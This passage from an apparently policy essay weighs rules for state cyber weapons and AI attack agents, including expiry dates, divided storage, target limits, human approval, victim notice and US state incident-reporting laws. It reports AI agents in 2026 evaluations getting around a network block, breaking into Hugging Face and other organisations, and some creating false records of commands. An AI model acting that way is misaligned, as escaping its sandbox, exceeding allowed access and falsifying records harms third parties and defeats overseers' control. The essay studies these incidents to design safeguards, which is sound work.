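An inventory would list every exploit, every copy of a model's weights and everyone with access to them. Each exploit and copy would have an expiry date, after which the agency would have to disclose the flaw or delete the copy unless officials voted to extend the date. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), officials review withheld flaws every year, but permission to withhold them does not expire automatically.

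The expiry date for keeping a flaw secret is an inference from the EternalBlue case. The NSA knew of the flaw that EternalBlue exploits by early 2012, so under a two-year limit it would have had to tell Microsoft by early 2014, while the company still supported Windows XP. For flaws found with an unreleased model, a limit of about six months would roughly match that model's lead over open-weight models.

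Inspectors, such as Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, could enforce the rule by comparing the list with what is on the agency's machines. The agency would lose some exploits that still worked, including a few for equipment that only its targets use, so the rule would need exceptions. The list would also help a thief decide what to take, which is a reason to leave out technical details.

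Dividing storage prevents any single employee or intruder from reaching everything. This rule is an inference from the CIA and Trenchant thefts. An agency can keep exploits in separate stores with different administrators, but a model needs all its weights together to run. The owner can still encrypt the stored copies, split the key between two people, and store the weights separately from the list of flaws the model has found. The owner can use RAND's security levels to specify what kind of attacker each store should withstand.

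Security inspectors would enforce the division of tools into separate stores inside an agency, and the government could write it into contracts with firms such as Trenchant. The division would require extra staff and cause some delay when an operation needed tools from two stores.

An agency that suspected a theft would have to warn the makers of the affected products promptly. The VEP charter requires action only when an agency learns that someone else is exploiting a flaw. Requiring a warning as soon as theft is suspected is an inference from the Shadow Brokers case, in which Cisco and Fortinet learned of their flaws only when the tools became public.

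The agency would need to decide how strongly it must suspect a theft before warning the software makers. If a theft would do ten times as much harm as the flaws are worth, the agency should warn them once it thinks a theft is more than 10% likely, though it would sometimes give up good tools over a false alarm. The equities board could set the deadline and check that agencies met it. A warning cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, but the owner could give software makers early access to the same model so that they could look for flaws before the thief did.

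### Limiting an attack and telling its victims

Stuxnet's makers gave it an end date and made it check for the right equipment. In 2017, Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argued that attackers who know enough about a target can design a weapon that affects only that target. In a 2021 essay for Lawfare, Perri Adams, Dave Aitel and two colleagues called on states to test their tools and restrain automated attacks.

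With an AI system, the limits have to be outside the model, since Mythos 5's reasoning raised doubts and then dismissed them. A separate program could block every address not on an approved list and cut the connection after 48 hours. Commanders and their lawyers would have to enforce the limits, because outsiders cannot see them. This approach would require intelligence work before the attack, and the operation would fail if the target moved to a new address.

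Human approval would add flexibility, because the system could pause for a decision when it reached an organisation that nobody had approved. Brigadier General Novotny has promised that Cyber Command will keep a human in control of its tools, but not that a person will approve each new target. The stricter rule, requiring approval for each new target, is an inference from the 2026 evaluation incidents.

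How much work this rule creates depends on what counts as a target. OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, and approving them all at one minute each would have taken 293 hours. But the agents used the systems of only five outside organisations, so approving each organisation would have taken five decisions. Commanders would enforce this rule too, and they could still decide badly, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the June run continue.

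The last rule would require whoever ran the attack to tell the people it harmed. This requirement is an inference from incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic contacted affected organisations. Two of those Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins. Withers proposes related international norms that would make developers and users accountable for what their agents do.

A regulator could fine a company that failed to warn the owners of affected computers. An intelligence agency would object that such warnings expose its operations, but it could send them through a cyber defence body once an operation was over, without saying who was responsible. Only an inspector with access to the agency's records could check whether it had complied. In 2021 the FBI set a partial precedent for this kind of notice when it deleted hackers' programs from hundreds of American email servers under a court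 warrant and then tried to notify the owners.

### The rules tested on four cases

The table shows the estimated effect each rule would have had on the harm in each case if the tool's owner had followed it. For NotPetya, the owner is Russia.

| Rule | EternalBlue | Williams's sales | NotPetya | 2026 evaluation incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before building | Probably no difference | No difference | Reduced | Reduced |
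| Inventory with expiry dates | Prevented most of it | Reduced | No difference | No difference |
| Divided storage | Perhaps reduced | Reduced | No difference | No difference |
| Prompt warning to vendors | Reduced | Reduced | No difference | No difference |
| Limits on targets and duration | No difference | No difference | Prevented most of it | Prevented at Anthropic, reduced at OpenAI |
| Human approval for new targets | No difference | No difference | Prevented | Prevented, if agents could not bypass it |
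| Notice to people harmed | No difference | Little difference | No difference | Reduced |

The limits on attacks help only when the owner's own system does the damage. They don't help when someone takes a tool, which is the only case the storage rules address. WannaCry's makers, for example, built the NSA's exploit and its DoublePulsar implant into their own worm, so limits in the rest of the NSA's attack software would not have restrained it.

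The estimate for expiry dates is the most reliable, because the dates of EternalBlue are fairly well known and a patch from 2014 would have reached most computers by 2017. A review would probably have changed little, since NSA officials discussed the danger and kept the flaw anyway. Nobody outside the investigation knows how the Shadow Brokers got the Windows tools, so the benefit of divided storage is a guess.

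Divided storage would have slowed Williams only if it had also applied to senior managers. If Trenchant had warned vendors as soon as it learned of the leak, whatever he had already sold might not have stayed useful for as long.

A rule requiring human approval would have prevented NotPetya, because it effectively bans worms that spread by themselves and so can't wait for permission. Russia would probably not have accepted the rule, and Russian reviewers might not have cared about foreign victims. The NSA could have weakened NotPetya without Russia's help by giving EternalBlue an expiry date. That would have removed one of the worm's ways of spreading, but the worm could still have used stolen passwords.

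A working block on internet access would have stopped all four incidents at Anthropic. OpenAI had such a block, but its agents found a way around it.

### Incident reporting in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public, including a victim such as Hugging Face, can also submit reports through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

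New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act uses the same thresholds as California's law to determine which models and companies are covered.

The statutory texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), define the same four kinds of incident. The 2026 evaluation incidents fit them poorly:

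| Reportable incident | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of weights, causing death or bodily injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on this scale | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | No known injury | No known injury |
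| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not |

The fourth definition excludes evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exclusion probably would not have helped OpenAI. OpenAI's agents got around network controls, and some created false records of commands. But they often described the attack openly in their reasoning, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

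California decided that the attack did not meet the threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Bailey (2026) had reached the same conclusion about the laws of California, New York and Illinois in July, in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*.

The first definition leaves a larger gap. If a thief copied the weights of the world's best hacking model, neither law would require a report until someone was physically hurt or the damage passed $1 billion. By then the thief might have been using the model for months. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 shows that lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

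An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it covered theft of weights, failures of critical controls and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

In August, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack and Opus 4.7's entry into a company's database, but not a thief copying a model's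 weights, because the definition concerns what models do.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken substantial engineering work and computing power and had delayed research. The technology executive Darren Kimura said competitors might find such burdens harder to bear. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to support the change, though this doesn't make the change a bad one.

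A reporting deadline would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it made the connection. It would matter more for incidents that a company has not published. California sued OpenAI in November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give full details. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, and would keep working with the attorney general.

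The state had subpoenaed OpenAI before suing (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Lawsuits and subpoenas can therefore address incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover, but they come months later and depend on a prosecutor taking an interest.

SB 53's penalties are also small. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller developers have to report incidents too, but the act sets no penalty for them. New York can fine large developers up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The state's regulator may also consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to require developers to report stolen weights without a new law.

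### The Pall Mall Process, export controls and sanctions

State laws like these apply to AI developers, while the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in February 2024, concerns governments and the companies that sell them hacking tools. Its code of practice for states, published in April 2025, is based on the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. It encourages governments to regulate the trade in these tools, check their suppliers and keep their own use lawful and proportionate.

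More than 20 states supported the code at first, but Russia, China and Israel did not. The code is voluntary, so a government that breaks it faces no penalty beyond criticism. It covers tools and services on the commercial market, which would include an AI attack system that an agency bought from a company but largely exclude one the agency built itself.

Export controls have legal force. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate such controls, has listed products specially designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software. Each member enforces the list through its own licensing law. In 2017 the members exempted information shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, because security researchers had warned that licences would slow this work.

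These rules don't fit AI well. Software that directs a model through break-ins could easily count as specially designed for intrusion, but a general-purpose model that also writes exploits probably would not. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a separate control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the control. The US government can still restrict particular models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Withers recommends more money for enforcing controls on AI chips. Those controls make it more expensive for rivals to train and run models, and chips, unlike weights, cannot be copied onto a portable drive.

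Sanctions punish buyers and brokers. The February 2026 sanctions on Operation Zero bar Americans from dealing with the broker and freeze any property it has in the United States. Operation Zero is based in St Petersburg, pays in cryptocurrency and sells to the Russian government, so it can probably carry on without American banks. The sanctions are more likely to deter its suppliers, since an American researcher who sells it an exploit now risks prosecution. They might not have stopped Williams, who kept selling after he learned that the FBI was investigating.

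### Where military and intelligence programmes are exempt

Both states' laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of "catastrophic risk." If the NSA lawfully used a company's model in an attack that caused $2 billion of damage abroad, the damage would not count as harm from a catastrophic risk. A loss of control that injured someone might still be reportable, because the definition of that kind of incident does not depend on catastrophic risk. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so secrecy terms in an NSA contract could override the duty to report.

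New York's law has no such clause about contracts, but it defines a developer as a private person or organisation, so it would not cover an agency that trained its own model. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Export controls restrict what others may sell abroad, and sanctions restrict whom they may deal with, but neither limits what a government agency builds for itself. The agency's main constraints are therefore the law of armed conflict, its own procedures, the equities process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, and secret oversight by its legislature, which is limited to what the legislature can find out. None of these clearly requires the agency to keep an inventory of its attack systems with expiry dates or to notify victims.

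### Whether restraint helps rivals

People who defend keeping flaws secret argue that Russia and China will keep theirs secret whatever the United States does. Dubber and Lazar make the same argument against banning military AI cyber agents. They argue that rogue states and criminals would ignore a ban, and that other states could hardly verify compliance, because an exploit loses its value once its owner reveals it. They also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent.

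According to Withers, the unreliability of AI systems gives a further advantage to attackers who do not mind hitting bystanders, because they lose less when a system goes wrong. In *The End of the Gray Zone* (2026), Bahrami, Chang and colleagues expect AI to make cyberattacks comparable to physical attacks, and call for "a more aggressive posture in offensive testing". Two of the five authors work for Dreadnode, which builds offensive cyber agents.

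This objection has little force against rules that only protect the weapons a state already holds. Inventories and divided storage cost money and take some time, but they leave the state with the same weapons. When a state neglects these precautions, its rivals gain, as Williams's sales show. A state therefore has more reason to guard its tools if it thinks its rivals are ruthless.

Warning vendors after a suspected theft usually gives up less than it seems. A rival that has stolen a flaw can use it against the owner's own hospitals and ministries, so the owner has already lost much of its advantage. The owner loses more when the alarm is false, because it gives up a flaw that the rival had not stolen.

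Expiry dates, limits on targets, human approval and notice to victims all reduce offensive power, as does any review that ends in refusal. An expired exploit might have been the only way into an enemy's network when a war began. Limits on targets make attacks narrower, and human approval makes them slower. Bahrami and colleagues cite Lennart Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma", the finding that a gain in speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the other two, so a state that insists on control should expect slower or weaker attacks.

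How much that matters depends on how useful the attacks would have been. The history in Bahrami and colleagues' own paper suggests that states have given up little so far. Cyberattacks helped Russia in Georgia in 2008 and American forces in Venezuela, but in both cases the attacker was much stronger and used them to support other forces. When Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy systems in 2022, the Ukrainians recovered quickly. Bahrami and colleagues think cyberattacks have done no more than this because human staff can prepare only so many at once, and they expect AI to remove that limit.

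If they are right, requiring an officer to approve each new target during a battle could be a serious handicap. The state could avoid much of the delay by approving a list of military targets in advance, so that the system needs approval only for organisations not on the list. Expiry dates could have similar exceptions for equipment that only an enemy's forces use.

Working without such rules gives a rival some advantages, but it also has drawbacks. NotPetya was fast and destructive partly because it had so few limits, but it also hit Russian companies and companies in countries that then blamed Moscow. Much of the damage did not help Russia's war against Ukraine.

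Dubber and Lazar's recommendations mostly avoid the problem of rivals, because each party can follow them without anyone else's agreement. Dubber and Lazar want states to keep such agents away from proxy groups, researchers to think carefully before publishing weights, and operators of essential services to divide their networks and keep manual controls. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from both a foreign government's AI system and one that its own government has lost.
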